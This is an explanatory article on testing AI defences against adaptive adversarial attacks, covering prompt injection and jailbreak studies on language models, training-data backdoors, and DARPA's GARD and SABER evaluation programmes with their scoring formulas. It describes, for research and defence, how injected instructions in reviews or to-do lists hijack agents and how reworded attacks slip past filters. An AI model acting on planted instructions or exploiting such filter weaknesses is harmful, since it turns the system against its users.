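# Testing defences against adversarial attacks with changing attack scenarios

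## Attacks, defences and why a fixed test misleads

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave, either through an input designed for that purpose or by tampering with the data from which the system learns. A defence is any change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to make such attacks fail. A fixed test runs a collection of known attacks against the defended system and measures the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. A low rate is weak evidence that the defence will stop the next attack, because an attacker who meets a defence can try something else. Since 2019, several research programmes and companies have therefore changed the attacks from one round of testing to the next.

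Researchers had fooled spam filters by 2004, but the best-known attacks involve image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, lists a familiar case in which classifiers mistook slightly altered stop signs for speed-limit signs, although a person would still see stop signs.

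With language models, the attack is usually text. An agent is a language model that can operate tools such as email or a bank account. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip, and a stranger has planted an instruction in one of the hotel reviews it reads, telling it to send a payment to the stranger's account. This attack is called prompt injection, and it hides instructions in material a model reads to turn the model against its user. It can work because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the review as a single run of text. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, point out that no separate channel marks which parts are commands and which are data. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a message that gets the model to give help it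 is meant to refuse.

All these attacks happen while the system is in use. An attacker can also act earlier by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples or altering existing ones. One form of poisoning leaves a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. NIST notes that a backdoor attacker needs control over both some of the training data and the later input.

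### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collected the field's advice on testing after later attacks had broken most published defences, and they put the threat model first. They argued that without one, either no experiment could disprove the claim that a defence works or any experiment could. For example, an attacker who may rewrite the model's weights will beat every defence. The attacker's goal also matters, since the maker of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and not about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

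Attackers usually have either white-box access, which lets them see the model's internals, including its parameters, or black-box access, which lets them only send queries and see the answers. A transfer attack needs neither, because the attacker builds it against a substitute model and then tries it on the target. Goodfellow and colleagues tried early on to explain why the same altered images fool networks with different designs and training sets. Transfer is unreliable, though. Bayoumi and colleagues took jailbreaks that had beaten one defended language model and tried each once on another model with the same defence, and 7% worked.

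Carlini and colleagues advised evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have long followed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, which allows the key to be secret but not the design. The defender can still keep something small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by sending queries.

An attack scenario consists of a threat model, a task and limits on both the attacker and the defender, all fixed for one test. The evaluator is the team that chooses the scenarios and scores the defences, and it is separate from the people who build the defences.

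### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence under test. Whether an attack is adaptive does not depend on how much access the attacker has, since an attacker who can only send queries can still learn from failed attempts and revise the attack.

In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2018) used a simple cipher to show why testing only against static attacks is misleading. The cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the known attack moves every letter back by 13. If the designer switches to 14 places, the known attack fails every time. The new cipher looks perfect when tested only against that attack, but it is no more secure than the old one, because the attacker only has to change one number.

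The builder of an AI defence can end up in the designer's position without cheating. To make a filter against prompt injection, a builder gathers past attacks and harmless texts, labels each and trains a model to tell them apart. Training favours whatever feature separates the two groups. According to *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), the attacks in many such datasets follow narrow patterns: they sit late in the prompt, contain particular strings or keep to a few topics. A filter can therefore score well by detecting the position or the string, and its score stays high if the test attacks follow the same patterns. But an attacker who rewords the instruction gets past the filter, and a harmless message that shares the pattern gets blocked. Withholding some attacks from the builders until the test helps only as far as those attacks differ in kind from the ones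 the builders had.

A defence that blocks a fixed attack can still let through attacks adapted to it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection, first with a hand-written attack from an existing benchmark and then with attacks that a second language model revised for each defended agent. The second model had six revisions per target and received only the success rate of each attempt. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini and defended by PIGuard, a filter built to detect injected instructions, the hand-written attack succeeded 0.0% of the time and the revised attacks 28.0%.

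Their breakdown by task helps explain the jump. The revised attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user's request named the action and all its details. They succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user left the action itself to outside material, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. In such tasks, a planted item can look like ordinary content, so a filter that looks for text resembling a command has little to detect.

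Image defences can fail in a similar way. Many attacks on classifiers use the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. A defence may scramble the gradient around a picture without correcting the model's wrong answers on slightly altered versions of it. These attacks then fail and the defence scores well, but an attacker who estimates the gradient from queries, or takes it from a substitute model, still finds the same wrong answers. This is why Carlini and colleagues warned against testing a defence with the attack used to train it. Even if that attack is the strongest known, it is probably no longer the strongest against a model tuned to resist it.

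Bayoumi and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on jailbreaks, using 300 harmful requests and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the fixed test each request came once, as a prompt from a public benchmark. In the other test an attacking language model had up to ten attempts, and read the reply after each failure. One defence, the self-reminder, adds a note telling the model to decline harmful requests. Spotlighting wraps the user's message in markers and tells the model to treat the contents as data. The layered defence does both and then has the model reread its own answer, replacing it with a refusal if it looks harmful. These were the attack success rates, in per cent:

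| Defence | Qwen, fixed list | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed list | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

The Llama columns matter most to somebody choosing a defence. On the fixed list, the self-reminder and spotlighting are one point apart, which is well within chance. When the attacker gets ten attempts, spotlighting fails almost twice as often as the self-reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues say the fixed test ranked the two in the wrong order, though it would be fairer to say it did not distinguish them.

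In a smaller run on 100 requests to Qwen, the layered defence failed on 11 requests against the fixed list and on 48 against the full attacker. An attacker who never saw the replies, and knew only that each attempt had failed, still succeeded on 41. Most of the rise therefore came from trying again and little from studying the defence, so "adaptive" slightly overstates what the full attacker does. The fixed test leaves out even an attacker who simply keeps trying.

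The general size of the gap is harder to estimate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on the small model Qwen3-4B, the best static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. But the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive figure from 40 chosen because they were vulnerable, so the comparison probably overstates the difference. Ma and colleagues found that one defence, Progent, which limits an agent to the tools needed for the user's request, held up against revised attacks, which succeeded at most 11% of the time on any type of task.

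A fixed list can also be so weak that any defence looks effective against it. Bayoumi and colleagues dropped two well-known collections of harmful prompts because their undefended models already refused nearly all of them, with attack success rates of only 0.7% and 2.2%.

### The worst case and the average case

An ordinary benchmark estimates how a system does on average. The evaluator draws a few hundred typical inputs, scores the answers and takes the mean:

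$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ an input, $y$ the right answer and $L$ a measure of error. For a security test, Carlini and colleagues give a different quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

The attacker may replace $x$ with any $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of it, as measured by $\mathcal{D}$, and the score counts the worst choice. The average outside the brackets is still easy to estimate by sampling, but the maximum inside is not, because nobody can check every permitted change. The evaluator has to search for harmful changes, and the attack success rate found this way is a lower bound on the true rate. A weak search can make this bound low, so a low measured rate may reflect either a strong defence or a poor test.

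Random testing can also miss failures that an attacker would find. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, so the system would be hard to distinguish from one that never fails. An attacker searches for failures instead of sampling at random, and will reuse a failing input after finding it.

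For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend combining results from several attacks input by input, counting the defence as beaten on an input if any of the attacks works. Suppose one attack beats a defence on 20 of 100 inputs and a second attack beats it on 20 others. The average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 40 of the 100.

### Why language models made testing harder

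The second formula depends on $\epsilon$, a limit on how far the attacker may alter the input. Researchers could agree on a limit for pictures. A common choice lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 0–255 brightness scale, which is too little to make a cat look like a dog to a person. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this is a narrow model of real attackers. It was still useful because laboratories could compare defences under the same rule, and because a defence that failed this test would almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

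Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, explain why no such limit applies to text. An attack on an image classifier has to preserve the picture's content, because changing the content could change the right answer. A language model that should never explain how to build a bomb should not do so whatever the user types. Role play, a very long conversation and a string of gibberish are therefore all fair attempts, and almost any text may be an attack.

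The score is also less certain than it is for image classifiers, because deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, which evaluators commonly leave to another language model. Such judges make mistakes, and attacks can fool them. In an extreme case that Rando and colleagues describe, a defence uses the evaluator's own judge as its filter and withholds every answer the judge marks as harmful, so it gets a perfect score by definition. Searching for the worst case is also harder, because text changes in whole words and has no smooth gradient to follow. Early in 2025, people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. A language model can automate the search by rewriting attacks, as in the work of Ma and colleagues, though nobody can show that it finds the worst case.

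Rando and colleagues report that some researchers are more hopeful about preventing jailbreaks. It might be a simpler problem than defending a classifier, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while a classifier must get every class right. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never produce.

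### Effectiveness and practicality

Refusing every request is a complete defence against jailbreaks, because the attack success rate is zero and no adaptive attacker can raise it. It also makes the system useless, but a test that measured only resistance to attack would still rank this defence first.

Evaluators need to judge a defence on both effectiveness and practicality. Effectiveness is how much harm the defence prevents, usually measured by the fall in attack success. Practicality depends on how much the defence burdens the people who run and use the system. A defence can reduce clean accuracy, which is how often the system is right when nobody is attacking it. It can also cause false refusals, which are legitimate requests that the defence blocks, and add computation and delay.

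These drawbacks can be large. In tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, removed harmless material that agents needed, which cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half. Bayoumi and colleagues measured false refusals on 250 safe requests worded to resemble dangerous ones. The layered defence raised the false refusal rate from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Ordinary users would see lower rates, since few of their requests resemble dangerous ones so closely. The extra computation was small, a single pass in which the model processes its answer and outputs one word.

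Stronger defences also added more false refusals for each point by which they lowered attack success. On Qwen, with ten attempts, the self-reminder lowered attack success by 11.7 percentage points for each percentage point it added to false refusals, compared with 6.3 for spotlighting and 2.9 for the layered defence. An earlier version of the layered defence applied the protection only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky, so that ordinary users would be less affected. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

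NIST recommends measuring such qualities together and plotting defences against one another, since a defence can be better on one axis and worse on another. The right trade-off depends on the use. Carlini and colleagues observe that if attacks are very unlikely and a successful one would do little damage, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

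## DARPA's GARD programme: an evaluator that keeps changing the scenarios

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticised existing defences for being designed against particular attacks and failing when tested against others. GARD would fund defences that cover the many attacks possible in a given situation. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), came out six days later and excluded research aimed only at specific attacks.

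The call illustrated the problem with adversarial training, the leading defence of the time, which trains a model on attacked inputs. This protects the model against any attack that keeps its changes small by one chosen measure, but attacks whose changes are small by a different measure still succeed. An evaluator who tested only the first kind of attack would give the defence a good score, so DARPA planned to vary the attacks, the sensors and the attacker's knowledge over four years.

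### Builders, testers and the Government Evaluator

DARPA divided the work among three parties. Several teams would build defences or develop the theory behind them. Another team would build the testbed, the software that runs every defence against every attack. An organisation funded to work on defences could not hold any part of the testbed contract. DARPA said this was to avoid conflicts of interest and get objective results. The third party, the Government Evaluator, would devise the scenarios and conduct the evaluations. DARPA filled this role outside the call, so bidders could not apply for it.

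Someone who builds a defence and also picks the attacks used to test it can unintentionally make it look stronger than it is, like the cipher designer in Carlini's example. GARD's rules took that choice away from the builders. The testbed team and the evaluator proposed the scenarios and attacks, though DARPA invited all the teams, including the builders, to join the discussion.

Priorities could differ between scenarios. One might give more weight to the amount of computation required, and another to avoiding a particular type of error. Armory's *Scenarios*, the testbed's public documentation, includes an early example from June 2020. The system under test sorts satellite pictures into 45 types of scene, with little or no human oversight. The attacker wants either to hide what a picture shows or to draw attention to the wrong place by making the picture look like something else. A single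 alteration, prepared in advance, has to work on many pictures. It can be a faint change across the whole image or a visible patch covering at most a quarter of it.

### Four years in three phases

DARPA planned 48 months of work, starting in December 2019. Each phase made the defender's task harder in several ways at once:

| Phase | Months | Sensors | Additions for the attacker | Additions for the defender |
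|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–12 | One camera or one audio source | Attacks on inputs, or poisoned training data | Recognising and locating objects, identifying sounds and speakers |
| 2 | 13–30 | Several cameras or audio sources | Black-box attacks, more resources, combined attacks, backdoors | Prediction, and fewer missed detections |
| 3 | 31–48 | Mixed kinds, such as video with sound | White-box attacks, still more resources | Defences that gather extra data or adapt during an attack |

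All the builders had to defend still images, as well as audio, video or both. In the first phase they could choose whether to defend against attacks on inputs or against poisoning.

The attacks seem to have become harder sooner than planned. The call scheduled white-box attacks for the third phase, but Armory's scenarios of June 2020, six months after the programme's planned start, already included a warning to builders to expect black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks.

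The teams were to face two evaluations a year, a less formal one near the middle of a phase and a main one towards its end, for a total of eight over the four years. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, a copy of the software's release notes, matches this plan, recording a version for an eighth evaluation in October 2023.

DARPA also required at least one physical-world scenario in each phase and allowed the rest to be digital or simulated. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image file after the camera has taken it, whereas in a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene itself, for instance by putting a sticker on a sign. A defence that guards only the data already inside the system cannot prevent a physical attack. But physical attacks are harder to carry out, because the pattern still has to work after being printed and photographed, despite distance, shadows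 and camera distortions.

### How much could surprise the builders?

GARD's rules limited surprise by giving builders "ample notice" of the scenarios before an evaluation and by allowing only published attacks.

The scenario documents gave builders detailed notice. For the satellite task, Armory's documents stated that the evaluation would use faint changes and patches, gave the maximum patch size, and warned that the patch's position and shape would vary. Builders also received a trained model to start from.

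There is good reason to tell the teams this much. As Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody can properly test a defence without a stated threat model. GARD's scenarios also brought new data, sensors and tasks. A team given a speech recogniser without warning might have failed because its software was incompatible, and the evaluator would have learned little about the idea behind the defence.

The drawback of announcing attacks in advance is that teams can prepare for those attacks specifically. A team that knows patches are coming can build a patch detector and score well, even though DARPA had set out to avoid such narrow defences. The evaluator could withhold only the details. According to Ecosyste.ms, the developers released practice data for new driving scenes and for poisoned audio before the sixth evaluation. Later versions added separate test scenes, and separate test triggers for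 the audio backdoors. A defence that had only memorised the practice triggers would probably have failed, but its builder still knew to expect audio backdoors.

The rule on published attacks also barred the teams from developing new attacks to advance their own research. DARPA gave no reason for this, but the call suggests one. It describes an arms race in which attacks were easier to design than defences, so funding more attacks would have helped the side already ahead. Using published attacks also lets outsiders repeat a test. An obvious objection to the rule is that real opponents can use unpublished attacks.

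The rule was looser than it sounds, because the list of attacks kept growing. The testbed team had to add new attacks as researchers published them and adapt them to the scenarios, for example by turning a digital attack into a physical one. DARPA also planned to explore several attacks at once, although no such combination had yet appeared in the literature. The evaluator could also tailor a published technique to the defence being tested. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong evaluation with attacks tailored in this way, and one was promised for most of Armory's scenarios.

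GARD therefore tested defences on new combinations of mostly familiar parts. In 2019 teams could not know which attacks researchers would publish by 2023, but they could revise their defences after each publication and before the next evaluation. The same rules would have allowed a stricter test, which the call does not provide for. The evaluator could have frozen each team's defence at the end of the first phase and run it against attacks published during the third. Success would have been direct evidence that a defence can stop attacks its builder had never seen.

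### The testbed

DARPA released GARD's tools to the public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). The company Two Six Technologies developed most of the testbed, Armory. Armory draws its attacks and defences from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD and that IBM and others extended during the programme. MITRE, a research non-profit, supplied datasets and scenarios. Google Research contributed plausible-looking defences with known flaws, so that evaluators could practise finding them.

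Bruce Draper, who became programme manager shortly before the work began, compared this openness to that of cryptography, where public attempts to break a design have improved it. In *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative interview from the year before funding ended, he said the toolbox was for developers and Armory was for the people who test their systems.

Armory's main technical contribution is to make attacks and defences interchangeable. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, a copy of the project's introduction, all attacks follow one standard form and all defences follow another. An evaluator writes a configuration file that names a dataset, model, attack and defence, and Armory runs the combination. The evaluator can change the attack by editing the file. Without these standard forms, every new attack would have needed custom code for each team's defence, and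 the twice-yearly changes would have taken much longer.

The scenarios changed a good deal. The documentation from 2020 covers satellite pictures, speaker identification and traffic signs with poisoned training data. By July 2021 Armory had added video, speech recognition and a task that combined radar with optical images, and in January 2022 it added simulated driving scenes. Ecosyste.ms lists the additions for the later evaluations, including tracking several objects at once, detecting objects from overhead and poisoning the training data of object detectors.

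Armory published results for simple reference defences in many of these scenarios. Most of the defences compress the input, in the hope that compression destroys the attacker's fine changes. The figures below show the percentage of correct answers for two of them, each against two kinds of attack:

| Task and defence | Attack | Defended, no attack | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
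| Satellite scenes, image compression | Faint change over the whole picture | 92 | 6 | 40 |
| Satellite scenes, image compression | Visible patch | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| Actions in video, video compression | Very faint change to frames | 92 | 0 | 81 |
| Actions in video, video compression | Altered border, a tenth of the frame | 93 | 0 | 3 |

Compression is nearly worthless for video against an altered border, but an evaluator who tried only faint changes would conclude that it is a fairly good defence. Even the faint attack succeeded when the evaluator allowed slightly larger changes. Roughly quadrupling the permitted change cut accuracy with the defence from 81% to 23%. On the satellite pictures, the attacker had prepared the changes against the undefended model, so an attacker who took the compression into account might have pushed the 40% lower.

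### From printed patches to a driving simulator

An object detector draws a labelled box around each thing it recognises in a picture. An adversarial patch is a pattern in the scene that disrupts the detector. GARD's work on patches used three kinds of test material in turn, each with a different compromise between realism and the freedom to change the attack.

The first was APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of real scenes containing printed patches. Each patch is designed to make a detector report an object from one of ten categories where there is none. The attacks are physical but static, because nobody can revise the patches in existing photographs.

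DAPRICOT, the successor, replaced the printed patches with green screens. Its photographers shot 15 scenes with screens of three shapes, from several distances, heights and angles, and recorded the lighting. An attacker can digitally fill the screen with any pattern and adjust the colours to suit the scene. Armory's term for these attacks is "physical-like".

Both tests used a score that rises as the detector reports more of the objects the attacker wants it to report. On the printed patches of APRICOT, the score was 5.7% with no defence and 4.6% with image compression. On DAPRICOT, the stronger of two adaptive attacks scored 91% with or without compression. Adaptation was not the only difference between the tests. APRICOT contains patches designed for three different detectors, but the test used only one, so many patches may have been tested on a detector they were not designed for. The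 DAPRICOT patterns also did not have to work after being printed. Still, someone who tested compression only on APRICOT would have seen little successful attack and would not have known how much more successful attacks could be.

The driving scenes that GARD added in January 2022 came from CARLA, an open-source simulator. *Talk Proposal* (2019) had made the case for it in the spring of GARD's first year. A simulator lets researchers repeat the same scene under different conditions, and it shortens the time between designing a pattern and testing it. The paper also suggested that a depth sensor might help protect a detector, since an attacker would then have to alter an object's shape as well as its colours.

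The CARLA scenarios tested this idea fairly directly. Detectors were scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more real objects with fewer false alarms. In the January 2022 version, the attacker could alter colours but not depth, and the depth sensor looked like an excellent defence. According to Armory, a medium-sized patch cut the score of a camera-only detector from 0.48 to 0.24, while the score of a detector that also measured depth fell only from 0.58 to 0.56.

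The evaluator then let the attacker falsify depth too, by up to 3 metres. In Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, the strongest patch lowered the camera-only detector's score from 0.79 to 0.38 and the score of the detector with depth from 0.90 to 0.50, which is almost the same fall. These tests used only 10 and 20 images, and the later one used a stronger attack, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a weaker attack in the later test produced the same pattern, with falls of 0.07 and 0.09. The extra sensor had helped mainly because the attacker was not allowed to tamper with it in the first scenario. Whether the second scenario is more realistic depends on how easily a real attacker could deceive a depth sensor by that much, which cannot be determined in a simulator.

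GARD's seventh evaluation used overhead views of simulated streets. Each image contained a green rectangle that the attacker could fill with any pattern. Software pasted the pattern into the image after the simulator had rendered the scene.

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, pointed out this shortcut and tested what difference it made. Most of them worked at Intel, and DARPA partly paid for the research under the GARD call. They rebuilt the evaluation's 20 scenes and had CARLA draw the patches itself, so that weather, lighting and nearby objects affected how the patches looked. An ordinary attack, designed without regard to the drawing process, lowered the detection score only from about 43% to 39%. An attack that took the drawing process into account lowered it to zero. When the researchers limited the change to 8 of the 255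 brightness steps, so that the altered patch looked like the harmless street art it started from, the score still fell to 4%.

The pasted patches could therefore mislead an evaluator in two ways. They make a naive attacker look more dangerous than they would be on a street, because pasting avoids distortions that would ruin the pattern. They also provide little evidence about a capable attacker who designs patches to withstand those distortions. GARD placed no limit on how strange a patch could look, so a defence that searches for strange textures could do well in the evaluation but miss a patch that resembles street art. That last point is a guess, since Xu and colleagues tested their patches only on an undefended detector.

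They also printed altered pictures, though only six, on an office laser printer, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to an image classifier. With changes of up to 8 brightness steps, the ordinary attack fooled the classifier on all six digital files, but the classifier got three right after printing. When the attack allowed for the printer and camera, the classifier got none of the printed pictures right.

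It is unclear how strictly GARD kept its rule of one physical scenario per phase. APRICOT, a set of photographs of real patches, fits the rule. The public scenarios from mid-2021 onwards rely on green screens and simulation. The public documentation describes no tests with real objects in the later phases, though the evaluators may have run some.

### How the teams' defences did

Armory's documentation gives scores for reference defences such as image compression, but none for the defences that GARD's own teams built. No public table appears to compare the teams' defences over the eight evaluations. The teams probably described much of their work in research papers, since DARPA listed publications as a deliverable. But people who build a defence usually choose the tests in their own papers, and GARD had appointed an independent evaluator to avoid that. Outsiders cannot check whether any team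 reached DARPA's numerical targets, or whether a defence that did well in one round still worked after the scenario changed.

In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences against noise patterns and physical attacks. He gave no figures, and a state-of-the-art defence can still fail often.

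In the interview with the Open Source Initiative, Draper doubted that anyone would find a single defence that would be "perfect forever". Draper hoped developers would share one toolbox, so that when someone published a new attack, others could write a defence and distribute it quickly. This is more modest than the aim DARPA announced in 2019, which was to build defences broad enough to cover attacks in advance. Draper also said that theory was behind practice. Cryptographers can relate the length of a key to the security it provides, but GARD's researchers had found no equivalent for AI systems.

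### After GARD: red teams in the field

GARD wound down in the 2024 budget year. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for the programme for that year and nothing for 2025. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the US military. Armory's developers reserved the original version for GARD's teams and reworked it into a more flexible library for everyone else.

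DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), responds to the weakness that the patch tests exposed. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) observed that most demonstrations of attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model. Such results may not show how well an attack would work in a military operation. SABER sends a red team (a group authorised to act as the enemy) against complete machines. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the targets are autonomous ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years.

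*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation by SABER's programme manager, sets out the plan. Blue teams provide existing systems, and the red team selects and combines ways to attack them. A government team develops new techniques and helps carry out the attacks, so SABER is not restricted to published attacks as GARD was. GARD also focused on the model alone, whereas SABER's red team may combine deceptive inputs with hacking, physical objects and electronic warfare, as long as the attack makes the AI fail.

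Bastian planned two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough country. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise contains four experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, so the attackers can learn from one and improve their attacks for the next. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

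SABER scores the attackers, whereas GARD scored the defences. Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ is the time needed to prepare the attack and $C$ is its cost, with $T$ and $C$ scaled to a common range. The weights $\theta$ add up to one. $R$ rises as attacks do more damage, or become faster to prepare or cheaper. If the three weights are equal and the first attack halves the vehicle's speed, with $T$ and $C$ both at 1, $R$ is 1.2. If a later attack cuts the speed to a quarter of normal, with $T$ and $C$ both at 0.75, $R$ is about 1.71, an increase of 43%. The plan calls for a 20% increase over the first experiment by the third, and sets a goal of 40% by the fourth.

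A rising score would show that the red team is getting better at attacking one particular machine. It would not by itself show that any defence works, although the improved red team would test a defence much harder than a pasted patch would. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

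## How GARD scores a defence: accuracy recovered and the cost of recovering it

GARD judged a defence mainly by how much of the accuracy lost to an attack it restored. The calculation in DARPA's call for proposals uses four accuracies for the same task:

- $N$: no attack and no defence
- $P$: under attack, with no defence
- $B$: under attack, with a standard baseline defence
- $M$: under attack, with the new defence

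DARPA combined these into two scores. The Defence Figure of Merit is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers:

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}$$

It is 0 if the defence makes no difference, 1 if accuracy returns to its level without an attack, and negative if the defence makes things worse. The Defence Improvement over Baseline Defence, or improvement ratio for short, divides the new defence's gain by the baseline's gain:

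$$\text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

A ratio above 1 means the new defence beats the baseline, provided the baseline helps at all. DARPA suggested adversarial training as a baseline.

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack. The baseline defence raises accuracy under attack to 40%, and the new defence raises it to 50%. The attack lowered accuracy by 80 percentage points and the new defence recovered 40 of them, so its figure of merit is 0.50. The baseline recovered 30 points, so the improvement ratio is 40/30, or 1.33.

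DARPA set targets for each phase, which a defence had to exceed:

| Phase | Figure of merit, all tasks | Improvement ratio, images | Improvement ratio, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The example passes the first phase, though only just on the improvement ratio, and fails the second on both scores.

A simpler score would be the plain gain, $M-P$, which DARPA listed as a supplementary measure. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of defences for image classifiers, uses this score, but the gain needed depends on the damage the attack does. If an attack leaves the undefended system 85% accurate, a gain of 10 points may be good, but if it leaves the system 40% accurate, the study's minimum is 25. The figure of merit adjusts for this automatically by dividing by the damage.

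DARPA expected the figure of merit to depend on how defensible a scenario was. It considered the improvement ratio better for comparing results across scenarios, because the baseline would face the same difficulties as the new defence. Within a single scenario, $N$, $P$ and $B$ are the same for every team, so both scores rank the defences in order of $M$, as long as the baseline is better than no defence.

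### Targets that no defence could reach

The improvement ratio equals the new defence's figure of merit divided by the baseline's:

$$\text{DIBD} = \frac{(M-P)/(N-P)}{(B-P)/(N-P)}$$

If a perfect defence has a figure of merit of 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the baseline's figure of merit. In the example, the baseline's figure of merit is 0.375, so the highest possible ratio is 2.67. Exceeding the third-phase target of 3 would require an accuracy above 100%.

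A defence can therefore reach a ratio of 3 only if the baseline recovers less than about a third of the lost accuracy. The sound and video targets are a ratio of 100, which requires the baseline to recover less than about a hundredth. DARPA presumably expected existing defences to be almost useless against sound and video attacks. According to the call, nobody had yet published a physical attack on audio systems, or a defence against one.

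Armory's results for its compression baselines show how much the ceiling varies. The accuracies are percentages:

| Task and attack | $N$ | $P$ | $B$ | Baseline's figure of merit | Ratio for a perfect defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures, faint change | 93 | 6 | 40 | 0.39 | 2.56 |
| Satellite pictures, visible patch | 93 | 23 | 21 | −0.03 | −35 |
| Video, very faint change | 92 | 0 | 81 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
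| Video, change nearly four times larger | 92 | 0 | 23 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Video, border covering 10% of the frame | 92 | 0 | 3 | 0.03 | 31 |
| Video, border covering 15% | 92 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 92 |
| Video, border covering 20% | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

For the visible patch, compression slightly lowered accuracy, so the score's denominator is negative and a perfect defence scores −35. A defence that cut accuracy from 23% to 18% would score +2.5, which is above the second-phase target for images.

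The video rows have a different problem. Each test used 100 clips, so an accuracy of 1% means that the system with the baseline got one clip right. If it had got two right, the ceiling would have been 46 instead of 92, and if it had got none right, there would be no score. A ratio of 30 or 90 may therefore show little except that the baseline failed. Averaging such ratios over scenarios would be worse, because the scenarios with the weakest baselines would dominate the average.

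DARPA tried to allow for chance. It asked for histograms of both scores over random samples of inputs, and said the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of the resulting values. That could mean that nine samples in ten have to meet the target or, much more leniently, that only the best tenth have to. The stricter reading seems likelier, but the wording does not settle it. It is also unclear from the call whether a defence had to meet both targets or only one. If one was enough, an unreachable ratio would have mattered much less.

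### A weak attack makes any defence look good

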